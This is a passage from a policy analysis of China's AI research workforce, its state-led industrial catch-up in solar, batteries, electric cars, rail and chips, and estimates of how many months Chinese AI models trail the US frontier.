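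Shi and colleagues matched each returnee with a scientist of similar education and early record who had stayed in academia abroad. After returning, the scientists published 27 percent more papers than their matches, and 144 percent more as last author, the position that usually marks the head of a laboratory. After controlling for funding and team size, the last-author advantage fell to about 40 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving young scientists money and students earlier than American universities would have. The program cost less than 0.5 percent of China's academic research budget, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*.

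These results may not carry over to frontier AI. The returnees did best relative to their peers in chemistry and the life sciences, where a young professor needs equipment and a large team. A language-model researcher needs compute. At the unofficial prices of October 2026, a 10 million yuan start-up grant would pay for about 230 H200s for three months, far too few to train a leading model.

American investigations of Thousand Talents recruits made the program a liability for them, and Beijing stopped publicizing it. Reuters reported in 2023 that Qiming, a program under the industry ministry, had largely replaced it and offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan. Qiming doesn't publish the names of its recruits, so nobody outside the government can repeat Shi and colleagues' study on them.

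The K visa, available since October 2025, is meant for young foreigners in science and technology and doesn't require an employer's invitation. There is little sign that it has brought in AI researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had made the opposite move. The ratio appears to exclude Chinese researchers who returned home.

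### How many came back?

Sheehan and Zhuang provide the best measure of how many AI researchers return to China. They took the 100 Chinese-educated researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who worked at US institutions and looked them up again in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share of returnees could plausibly be from 5 to 18 percent.

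This rate is low given six years of visa delays, suspicion of espionage and pandemic travel bans. It covers only researchers who had reached the United States by 2019, so it can't show whether younger researchers return more often or never leave China.

Other fields show more movement. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* describes a 2026 working paper on returnees who published in elite journals of chemistry, physics and the life sciences. Their number rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The share of Chinese science and engineering doctorate recipients still in the United States five years after graduating fell from more than 90 percent to about 83 percent, so the share who had left nearly doubled.

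National totals are much less useful. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ đánh mất những bộ óc hàng đầu*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that 535,600 Chinese students returned home in 2025 and that 668 ethnic Chinese professors left American posts between 2022 and 2026. The student figure covers every subject from accounting to music, and the professors come from many fields and didn't all go to China.

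The few AI researchers who return to China can have a disproportionate influence. Of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten, two founded start-ups and two took leading roles at large technology companies. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* describes two later recruits. Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in February 2025 to run its model research. Yao Shunyu, who went from the Yao Class to Princeton and then OpenAI, joined Tencent in December 2025 and was in charge of all its foundation models by July 2026.

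Private companies gave these two people their jobs, authority over large teams, and compute for those teams. A state program might have added a bonus or a housing subsidy, but it could not have offered either of them a leading laboratory to run.

### Keeping researchers in the country

For years, Beijing has limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, leading academics and executives of state companies. It has now extended the practice to private AI companies.

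| Date | Reported step |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff begin handing over their passports; authorities warn AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States |
| May 2026 | Founders, researchers and executives in advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba need approval to travel |
| July 2026 | New investment rules restrict sending technical staff abroad |
| September 2026 | Exit bans cover people who endanger industrial or technological security; the families of some executives need approval to travel |

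The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* and Fortune (2026) describe the first two steps, both relying on other outlets' reports that cite unnamed sources. The others are easier to date. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* covers the investment rules, and The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) covers the exit bans. On the curbs for families, Bloomberg reports in Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* that officials have notified several people and plan to add more. There are no public figures on how many researchers need permission or how often they get it.

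Officials worry about leaks and about losing companies as well as people. Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, increased those fears, and Beijing eventually ordered Meta to undo the deal.

The travel limits can keep a well-known researcher in China, but they also give younger ones a reason to leave before they become important enough to need permission. Bloomberg makes this point about engineers with global ambitions. The limits also work against the recruitment programs. A researcher at OpenAI with an offer from Tencent now has to consider that the move may be hard to reverse and that a spouse and children may also need permission to travel. If such fears deter even a few people like Wu and Yao, China could lose more than it gains by keeping its current staff, most of whom were not about to leave.

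Researchers who can't travel can still read papers and download code, but they miss the informal conversations in which people explain what failed and which published results didn't hold up. Missing them matters more as leading laboratories publish less about their methods.

The United States is also reducing contact. In March 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would not accept papers from organizations under US sanctions. In response, China's main federation of scientific societies stopped funding travel to the conference and said it would no longer count NeurIPS papers in its evaluations, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026). Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* reports that the organizers soon apologized and changed the text. A proposed US rule would also stop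 scientists from using federal money for joint work with China, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026).

The boycott could also make the best dataset less reliable. If Chinese researchers sent fewer papers to NeurIPS in 2026, China's share of authors would fall even if no researchers moved to another country.

### What conference papers miss

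NeurIPS selects papers for new ideas, mostly ones that a small team can test. Training a frontier model also requires people who can clean trillions of words of data, keep thousands of chips working together and decide whether a failing training run is worth saving, and much of this work never becomes a conference paper.

Conference counts probably understate the number of frontier researchers in the United States, because someone who stops publishing after joining OpenAI or Anthropic disappears from the sample, while a professor at Tsinghua stays in it. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that Peking University and Tsinghua now top the ranking of institutions. Both are excellent places to train researchers, but neither competes with Google or DeepSeek to build the most capable model.

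Technical reports on finished models are a better guide to who can build one. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labeled data, 17 handled business and compliance, and two had mixed roles. The Hoover Institution found 31 people listed on all seven papers it studied. DeepSeek credits people who have left the company, so its author lists don't show who still works there.

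About 150 researchers and engineers were enough to build DeepSeek's V3, and China has thousands of NeurIPS authors. China is more likely to lack people who have run very large training jobs, and researchers can only get that experience at a laboratory with a very large cluster. Export controls therefore limit China's supply of both chips and experienced researchers. Hiring from Google or OpenAI is the quickest way around this.

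### The state-backed laboratories

China also has AI laboratories that the state founded and funds. The three best known are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, both founded in 2018, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020. They mattered most before private companies took large language models seriously.

In April 2021 Peng Cheng and Huawei published PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters that they trained on 2,048 Ascend chips. Two months later BAAI presented Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. That was ten times as many as GPT-3, but Wu Dao was a mixture-of-experts model that used only some of its parameters for each word, so the comparison exaggerated its size. Few people used either model. Shanghai AI Laboratory has since published the InternLM models and OpenCompass, a set of tests that many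 Chinese developers use.

BAAI probably contributed most by giving researchers early experience with large models. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, led the Wu Dao project and helped found Zhipu. Moonshot's Yang also worked on Wu Dao. BAAI gave such researchers an unusual amount of compute two years before ChatGPT made investors willing to pay for it. BAAI deserves only part of the credit, because Zhipu grew out of Tang's university laboratory in 2019, before Wu Dao, and Yang was already an accomplished researcher.

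The influence of the other two is harder to trace. Both train doctoral students jointly with universities, but none of the main datasets counts how many of their former students and staff work at private companies. Zegart and Johnston do link 53 of 211 DeepSeek authors to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a huge state research organization, but only 18 directly and the rest through one of its 153 affiliated institutions. Many of these links may be degrees, since the academy runs its own university.

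### Programs, universities or private companies?

The timing of each possible cause rules out several explanations for the rise between 2019 and 2022.

| Possible cause | Start | Could it explain the rise from 2019 to 2022? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New AI degrees | First graduates in 2023 | No |
| Talent programs | 2008 | Only a little, because few researchers returned |
| US visa pressure | 2018 | Partly |
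| Pandemic travel restrictions | 2020 | Partly |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and similar companies | 2023 | No, but perhaps the rise since then |
| Chinese travel limits on private AI staff | 2025 | No |

Researchers returning from the United States account for little of the increase in China's share of authors. Chinese-educated researchers at US institutions made up 16 percent of all authors in 2019. If one in ten of them had moved to China by 2022, their moves would have raised China's share by 1.6 percentage points, less than a tenth of the actual 17-point increase. Some of them would have returned even without a program.

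Top researchers from other countries also became more likely to stay home. MacroPolo found that the share of top researchers working outside their home country fell from 55 to 42 percent between 2019 and 2022. Nearly all top Indian researchers worked abroad in 2019, but a fifth worked in India by 2022, though India had no recruitment drive on China's scale. The pandemic and stricter visa rules probably kept many researchers at home.

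China's older universities deserve more credit for its supply of AI researchers than any talent program does. They are state institutions, so the government did help train these researchers, but mainly through decades of ordinary spending on science and education. State plans for AI came too late to train most of the people who now lead China's laboratories.

Talent programs may have helped more by bringing back teachers. If a tenth of Young Thousand Talents' 3,500 recruits worked on AI and each supervised ten doctoral students, they would have trained another 3,500 researchers. The working paper on other sciences supports this idea, showing that local scientists' work improved by about 15 percent, measured by citations, within three years of their first paper with a returnee. But the gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics, and nobody has repeated the analysis for AI.

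Since 2023, private laboratories have probably been the main reason for ambitious researchers to stay in China or return. MacroPolo (2019) estimated that about three quarters of the China-educated scientists who had published at NeurIPS over the previous decade worked abroad. At the time, people who wanted to build the best models had few places in China to do it. US policy may now make staying more attractive, but the 2025 data can't show this yet, since most researchers in the sample chose where to study years before the latest visa restrictions and funding cuts.

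The private laboratories want many more people. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department. China can probably supply the graduates. But if DeepSeek doubles its research staff and its compute grows by only 50%, each researcher will have 25% less compute.

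## Testing the comparison with solar, batteries, electric cars and high-speed rail

China can train AI researchers more easily than it can make the chips they need. People who expect the chip shortage to end often point to other industries in which China once lagged and now leads. Xia (2026), in *Why China Succeeds*, gives a broad version of this view. He credits China's rise to the Communist Party's capacity to organize, more than to any single policy, and projects eventual breakthroughs in the technologies over which China and the United States compete. Applied to chips, the argument goes:

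1. China started far behind in solar panels, batteries, electric cars and high-speed trains, and caught up.
2. State direction caused it to catch up.
3. Advanced chips resemble those industries in the ways that mattered.
4. State direction will therefore bring China level in advanced chips too.

China did catch up, and state direction was one of several causes. The weak step is the resemblance between those industries and advanced chips.

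### From lagging to leading

| Industry | Starting position | Main policy instruments | Time to parity | World share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar panels | Almost no industry in 2000 | Cheap land, loans and cash from cities; later, payments for installing panels | About 10 years | Over 80% of each manufacturing stage |
| Car batteries | Behind Japan and South Korea in 2010 | Subsidies for car buyers, for some years only with approved batteries | About 10 years | Over 75% of production, 2024 |
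| Electric cars | Weak domestic carmakers in 2009 | Buyer subsidies until 2022, tax exemptions, free license plates, chargers | 12–14 years | Over 70% of production, 2024 |
| High-speed trains | Only slower trains of its own in 2004 | A single state buyer, foreign licenses, huge orders | About 13 years | About two thirds of the world's high-speed track |

The times run from the first serious government support to when leading Chinese producers roughly matched foreign ones on price and quality, so they involve some judgment. The production shares come from the International Energy Agency and count everything made in China, including Teslas built in Shanghai.

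The length of China's high-speed track is a poor measure of its success in making trains, because it mostly reflects how much the government has built at home. Chinese companies have sold few high-speed trains abroad, and state support continues. Boullenois and colleagues report that CRRC, the state-owned company that makes the trains, is still the seventh-largest recipient of direct subsidies among China's listed companies.

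China set up its national chip fund in 2014. If chips took as long as these four industries, China would reach parity between 2024 and 2028. Parity by then is very unlikely for AI chips, since the chip Huawei plans for 2027 is supposed to match the processing power of one that Nvidia released in 2022.

### How the technology arrived

Chinese solar companies could buy much of the technology along with their machines. In the 2000s, American and European toolmakers sold them complete production lines. The founder of Suntech, one of the first big Chinese producers, had learned to make solar cells at a university in Australia. A new company still had to run its lines well and cheaply, but it didn't have to invent the cell or the equipment.

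China's leading battery maker, CATL, grew out of ATL, which started with an American patent license and has belonged to the Japanese electronics company TDK since 2005. CATL's founder had spent about a decade making batteries for portable devices before making them for cars.

China's railway ministry was the country's only buyer of high-speed trains, and in 2004 it used that position to require foreign bidders to transfer technology to a Chinese partner. Kawasaki, Alstom and Bombardier won contracts, and Siemens followed in 2005. China imported the first trains whole and then built more of them under license. By 2017 the Fuxing, a train designed by Chinese engineers, was in service.

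China required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with Chinese companies, but in 2018 it let Tesla own its Shanghai factory outright. Production began at the end of 2019. Tesla came to buy most of the factory's parts from suppliers in China, who could then sell better parts to Chinese carmakers. Tesla's cars also pressured Chinese brands to improve.

Other countries' chip industries had similar help. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Taiwan's government developed its first chipmaking processes with the American company RCA. South Korea's three big chipmakers formed 22 technology alliances with foreign companies between 1983 and 1985. Japan's industry ministry decided which companies could license foreign technology,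 and in 40 percent of cases it forced changes that favored the Japanese side. All three countries were American allies, and American companies were willing to share their technology.

These are only a few countries, and none had to do without foreign help, so their history doesn't prove that a country can't succeed without it. Xia points to the nuclear weapons and satellite that China developed in its first decades under Communist rule. But a weapons program succeeds if a few very expensive devices work, whereas AI developers need millions of chips at a price they can afford.

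### How much of it did the state cause?

The state's role is clearest in high-speed rail, where the state bought the trains, built the lines and owned the manufacturers. The other industries had many private companies that might have grown without state help.

In *Ray of Hope?* (2025), Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues compare Chinese cities that subsidized solar power with cities that never did. They read the regulations of 358 cities and found 78 subsidies, which 43 cities had introduced by 2020. Among the cities without subsidies, they gave more weight to those whose solar industries had previously followed a similar path to those in the subsidizing cities. They then estimated the effect of the subsidies from how far the two groups diverged after the subsidies began.

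Solar patents rose by 64 percent in the subsidized cities, or about eight a year in an average city. Output, exports and the number of companies rose too. Subsidies for production and innovation did more for the industry than subsidies for installing panels.

Cities can also gain by taking business from their neighbors, so the researchers built a model of the whole country. They estimate that the subsidies caused 45 percent of the growth in solar innovation, 38 percent of the growth in revenue and half of the fall in prices. Each dollar of subsidy brought $1.65 of benefits to Chinese citizens, not counting environmental gains.

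The national estimates are less certain than the city results because they depend on the model's assumptions. The finding that innovation subsidies gave the best value also depends on these assumptions, since no city offered them without production subsidies. Some cities may also have introduced subsidies when a local company was already about to expand, which a comparison of past trends wouldn't reveal. Even if the estimates are right, more than half of the growth in innovation and revenue had other causes, including demand from Europe, where governments paid generously for solar power.

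*Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured how much battery makers learn from experience. Battery makers keep their costs secret, so the researchers inferred them from the prices of electric cars in 13 countries between 2013 and 2020. Efficient companies also tend to sell more, which can look like learning. To separate the two, the researchers used the fact that some suppliers gained experience faster because they happened to sell to countries with generous subsidies for car buyers.

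If costs fall by a fraction r each time a company's total past production doubles, then

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

Barwick and colleagues put r at 7.5 percent in the first version of their study and at 9.2 percent in the current one. At those rates, ten doublings would cut costs by 54 to 62 percent. In the first version, learning explained 35.5 percent of the fall in battery costs, and technical progress across the industry explained another 39.9 percent.

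Learning also made subsidies more effective, because extra sales made batteries cheaper, which raised sales further. Subsidies alone would have raised worldwide sales of electric cars by 30 percent, while subsidies and learning together raised them by 170 percent.

From 2016 to 2019, China subsidized only electric cars with batteries from approved suppliers, all of them domestic. This moved production from more efficient Japanese and South Korean companies to Chinese ones, which then learned quickly. But Barwick and colleagues calculate that the same rule would have left China worse off in 2021–2024, when battery makers had less left to learn. Chipmaking is much older than the car battery industry, although each new process starts another period of fast learning.

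Xing, Liu and Zhang conclude that neither government support nor competition alone explains the rise of China's electric cars. This fits the evidence from solar and batteries. Subsidies enlarged the market, and companies competing in it lowered costs and improved their products.

Shipbuilding was a more expensive success. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) estimate in *Industrial Policy Implementation* that state support for shipyards from 2006 to 2013 was worth 624 billion yuan ($91 billion). China doesn't publish these subsidies, so they inferred them from how shipyards' costs changed after the policy began. The support raised China's share of the world market by more than 40 percent, mostly at the expense of Japan and South Korea. But every 100 yuan of support added only 18 yuan to the shipyards' lifetime profits.

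About 69 percent of the support helped new shipyards open, and this was the most wasteful part because it attracted small, inefficient companies. Support for production and investment went more to efficient shipyards. The researchers found that support during downturns would have been nearly twice as effective at raising profits as support during booms. The Big Fund's investment in the memory maker CXMT at the bottom of the market fits this finding, but the rush to build local data centers doesn't.

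China may have considered cheaper freight and a larger navy worth the cost. Spending could take it to first place in shipbuilding because new shipyards could buy or license the engines and designs they needed. Chinese makers of advanced chips often can't buy or license the equivalent technology.

### The cases that usually get left out

The comparison with solar, batteries, electric cars and high-speed rail includes only successes. China also spent decades trying to catch up in combustion engines, airliners and chips, with less success.

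Volkswagen formed its first Chinese joint venture in 1984, and China hoped that such partnerships would teach its own companies to make competitive cars. In 2020 foreign brands still had more than 60 percent of China's passenger car market. By 2024 Chinese brands had about 65 percent, largely because buyers had switched to electric cars and hybrids. *The Demise of the Global ICE Industry* explains that new companies often displace established ones when the underlying technology changes. Chinese carmakers overtook foreign ones partly by building cars that depend less on engines.

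The electric car subsidies did encourage innovation. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues found in *Industrial Policies and Innovation* that a 10 percent increase in the financial incentives companies received led to about 4 percent more electric car innovation. They found no evidence of an effect on gasoline cars.

China set up the state-owned aircraft maker COMAC in 2008, and its C919 airliner carried its first paying passengers in 2023. Despite an enormous home market and long-term state backing, COMAC delivered only about a dozen C919s in 2024, while Airbus delivered 766 aircraft. The C919's engines come from a joint venture between American and French companies, and in 2025 the US government suspended some sales of engine technology to COMAC for several weeks.

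The chip drives of the 1990s are the closest precedent. Under Project 908, approved in 1990, a factory in Wuxi licensed American technology but took about seven years to begin production, by which time its process was badly out of date. Project 909 moved faster and created Hua Hong, which began making memory chips with the Japanese company NEC in 1999 but lost a lot of money when prices collapsed in 2001. Hua Hong survived by making chips for other companies and is now a major foundry, but neither project brought China close to the frontier.

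These failures came long before the main export controls, so lack of access can't fully explain them. Goldberg and colleagues favor an explanation by the political scientist John Minnich. Until the 2010s, most of the chips China bought went into products for export, so it had less power to demand technology in return for market access than it had in cars or wind turbines. China's own demand has since grown, which would have made such bargains easier, but export controls now forbid many of them.

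### What Made in China 2025 achieved

Made in China 2025 is a fairer test than four chosen industries because it covered both successes and failures. Its ten priority areas included information technology, rail equipment, electric cars, ships, aircraft and medicine.

Beijing has never published an official assessment. South China Morning Post counted 86 percent of the plan's goals as met. Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025), in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, an assessment by the research firm Rhodium Group, give a more mixed verdict:

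- China depends less on imports than it did, partly because foreign companies moved production there to keep their customers.
- Newer Chinese companies gained market share from foreign ones in every targeted sector.
- In most of these sectors, Chinese companies still trail foreign competitors in worldwide revenue, market share and the most advanced technology.
- China remains highly dependent on foreign companies for advanced chips, airliners, high-end machine tools and many modern drugs.

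Both verdicts can be right, because a country can meet a target for making airliners while importing the engines. Mischer adds in *Made in China 2025* that technological self-reliance did not fully emerge as a priority until after 2015, so the original goals only partly measure progress toward what Beijing wants now. The current Five-Year Plan lists chips, machine tools and high-end instruments among the technologies that still need breakthroughs, which supports Rhodium's list of weaknesses.

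The US Chamber of Commerce commissioned Rhodium's assessment, which draws partly on interviews and surveys of the Chamber's members. These members compete with Chinese companies, so they know the products well but also have an interest in getting Washington to act. In the survey, 62 percent of foreign companies expected their Chinese competitors to catch up within five to ten years.

Boullenois and colleagues found that Chinese companies advanced most in industries with at least one of three features: high capital costs, a large home market (often with state support), and no established world leader. Chipmaking has the first two, but China still lags at the frontier. Heavy spending and guaranteed customers are therefore not enough when established companies are far ahead.

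### How advanced chips differ

| Feature | Solar panels | Batteries and electric cars | High-speed trains | Advanced chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the frontier | Gradual gains on silicon cells | Steady gains on lithium-ion cells | Little change in top speed since 2008 | A new process every two to three years |
| Access to foreign tools | Whole production lines for sale | Machines for sale | Licenses for complete trains | No EUV machines; limits on many others |
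| Tacit knowledge | Moderate, partly built into machines | High in battery production | Moderate, with foreign partners as teachers | Very high, in factories and among suppliers |
| Specialized suppliers | Many | Several for most steps | Several rival train makers | Often one to three for a critical step |
| Gains from scale | Large | 7.5–9.2% lower battery costs per doubling | Large, from huge orders | About 22% lower costs per doubling |

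A fast-moving frontier makes catching up much harder. Suppose a company is G years behind the leader, and each year it covers s years of the leader's past progress. It draws level after

years to parity = G / (s − 1)

A company that is eight years behind the leader and makes 1.5 years' worth of progress each year needs 16 years to catch up. If the leader stopped improving, the company would need only about five. Chinese train makers were close to the second case, because the fastest passenger trains have barely become faster since 2008.

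Battery production also requires tacit knowledge, which even experienced companies with good machines can lack at first. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues note that Tesla and Panasonic's battery factory in Nevada initially scrapped 80 to 90 percent of its output and took years to bring this down to 15 percent. Chipmakers face a similar problem across many more steps, and Chinese chipmakers often have to solve it without help from the companies that made their machines.

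Chipmaking is also vulnerable because many steps have only a few suppliers. Three companies have about 85 percent of the market for chip design software. If China had to replace 20 difficult machines, materials and programs, and had an independent 90 percent chance of mastering each within ten years, it would have only a 12 percent chance of mastering all 20. With five items, the chance would be 59 percent. The real odds may be better, since progress on one machine can help with another and China can smuggle or work around some of what it lacks.

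Gains from scale help whoever has produced the most. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that chipmaking costs fall by about 22 percent with each doubling of experience. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's experience has 2.3 times the leader's costs. At a battery learning rate of 7.5 percent, it would have about 1.3 times the leader's costs. This calculation assumes that companies learn only from their own production. Goldberg and colleagues found that companies also learn a great deal across borders, through shared customers and suppliers, but export controls cut some of those connections. A new factory costs about $20 billion (Bown and Wang, 2024), so the state can help a follower gain experience that private investors wouldn't pay for.

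Advanced chips also don't fit neatly into China's usual division of labor between private and state-owned companies. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) explains that Beijing prefers private companies in fast-moving industries such as electric cars and state-owned ones in capital-intensive and security-sensitive industries. Advanced chipmaking is fast-moving, capital-intensive and security-sensitive. CATL and BYD, the leading makers of batteries and electric cars, are private, while the chipmaker SMIC is state-owned.

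### Which chips should follow?

Mature chips, such as those in cars and household appliances, resemble solar panels. The technology changes slowly, Chinese factories already own many of the machines needed, and the home market is enormous. Rhodium counts mature chips among the industries where China makes more than it needs. If the comparison holds, China will keep gaining market share in these chips, with low prices and many weak producers. AI servers need some of them too, but they aren't the constraint on China's AI laboratories.

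Memory falls in between. Ordinary DRAM is a standard product, so a customer can switch suppliers more easily than a processor designer can switch foundries. CXMT's rise shows that long-term funding can work here. Rhodium also counts memory among the sectors where China has reduced its imports, but the reduction came partly from foreign companies' factories in China, so it overstates what Chinese companies can make themselves. If CXMT can keep buying and servicing its machines, it could plausibly match the leaders in ordinary DRAM by the early 2030s. High-bandwidth memory should take longer, because the leaders are improving it quickly and stacking the chips requires additional tacit knowledge.

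The outlook for advanced logic, the processors themselves, is worse. TSMC began mass production at 7 nm in 2018, and SMIC still uses a comparable process for Huawei's AI chips, so SMIC is roughly eight years behind in volume production. To catch up by 2034, it would have to make as much progress each year as TSMC makes in two. If it made 1.5 years' worth of progress annually, it would catch up in 2042. Xu, McElroy and colleagues at S&P Global expect production below 7 nm to remain difficult for Chinese companies for at least three to five years, which is compatible with either date.

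Lithography will probably decide which of these dates is closer. ASML took about 13 years to go from its first EUV test machines to volume production by its customers. At the same pace, China would go from its 2025 prototype to volume production in 2038. Having to replace ASML's suppliers could cancel out the advantage of copying a proven design, so the late 2030s or early 2040s is a reasonable guess for competitive Chinese EUV machines. Reaching parity in advanced logic much earlier would require another way of making chips.

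China's carmakers caught up when batteries replaced engines, and a new kind of chip could similarly reduce the value of TSMC's experience. Huawei's work on stacking circuits is a step in this direction, but Nvidia and TSMC are developing stacking too. The state can fund several such attempts, but it can't control when the technology will change.

Chinese chips can also add a lot of compute long before they reach parity with the best foreign ones. A driver who dislikes a Chinese car can usually buy another brand, but a Chinese laboratory that can't get enough Nvidia chips will use Huawei's.

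## Converting state support into months of frontier progress

State money, domestic chips and computing networks affect AI timelines only if they help Chinese laboratories build better models sooner. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail the US frontier in 2026 range from two to nine months.

### Which gap to use

Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, gives the longest record of the gap. From 2023 to 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the frontier by seven months on average. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026) and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July (Z.ai was formerly called Zhipu). Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, compares their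 hacking skills with those of US models.

| Measure | Chinese models | Gap in months | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's index, 2023–2025 | The best at each date | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | The data end in December 2025 |
| Epoch AI's index, since January 2026 | The best open-weight models | 4 on average | It leaves out closed Chinese models |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | Outsiders can't check the private tests |
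| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 overall, 4 on cyber | It covers fewer subjects than in April |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 | It covers only cyber |

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. V4 was close to GPT-5.5, the best US model in the comparison, in mathematics. It solved 97 percent of the problems in one public competition set, and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can get a flattering result without cheating, because it can report the tests on which its model does well, and public questions can end up in training data by accident.

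CAISI combines the results by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions:

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(d − c))

where c is the model's capability and d is the task's difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on the resulting scale and V4 scored 800. Every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of tasks on which V4 has an even chance.

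CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. These steps make its results more credible, even though The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Its finding that the gap is widening is less certain, because the gap has stayed roughly constant on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

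CAISI's estimate of the gap then fell from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2, but CAISI had also changed its tests. The April suite included abstract reasoning, on which V4 scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. The July suite left it out, which may account for some of the apparent progress.

AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a US model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. It warns that the newer figures don't show whether Chinese models will match the unusually large jump that US models made in April 2026.

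Percentage gaps between models' scores are a poor substitute for a lag measured in months because they depend heavily on the test. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports Stanford's finding that the best US and Chinese models are only 2.7 percent apart. In CAISI's results, however, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 1.4 percentage points in one mathematics test and by 36 points on PortBench.

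The measured gap also depends on how the months are counted. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, while GPT-5, which scored slightly lower, at 150, was more than eight months old. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that counting from the next model above will understate the gap and counting from the next model below will overstate it, and prefers to compare smooth trend lines.

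Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by an average of four months, and puts them 8 points behind. It also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points suggests a lag of about seven months. The two estimates probably differ because new models raise the frontier in jumps.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, seemed to narrow the gap further. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index shortly after release but had fallen to ninth by mid-September. Rankings exaggerate such changes, because several US companies can each release a slightly better model within weeks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire calls K3 probably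 the most capable Chinese model and says Moonshot claims it is comparable to Anthropic's Claude Fable.

Government testers found larger differences in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

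Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the model is six to seven months behind the frontier, and reports that the gap could grow to nine. Seven months is the best single figure for late 2026, with a plausible range of four to nine. All these estimates use release dates, so they miss any extra lead US developers have in unreleased models.

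### Turning compute into months

If the compute used to train frontier models grows g-fold each year, a k-fold difference in compute is worth

years = ln k / ln g

If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a laboratory with a fifth of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had a year ago.

| Change in compute | Months if g = 4 | Months if g = 5 | Months if g = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
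| Eightfold deficit | 18 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Doubling | 6 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 30 percent more | 2.3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Five is a reasonable assumption for g. Epoch AI's training compute estimates for GPT-4 in March 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 imply growth of about fourfold a year, although the Grok 4 estimate is speculative. An eightfold deficit is close to China's overall deficit with the United States, since about seven times as much AI compute has gone to the United States as to China since 2022.

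The formula predicts a gap of about 15 months, twice the observed gap. Its error is even larger for single models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which was released three months later. From that ratio, the formula predicts that Moonshot's model would be more than 20 months behind, but it was about seven months behind on the index.

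### Why Chinese models are closer than their compute suggests

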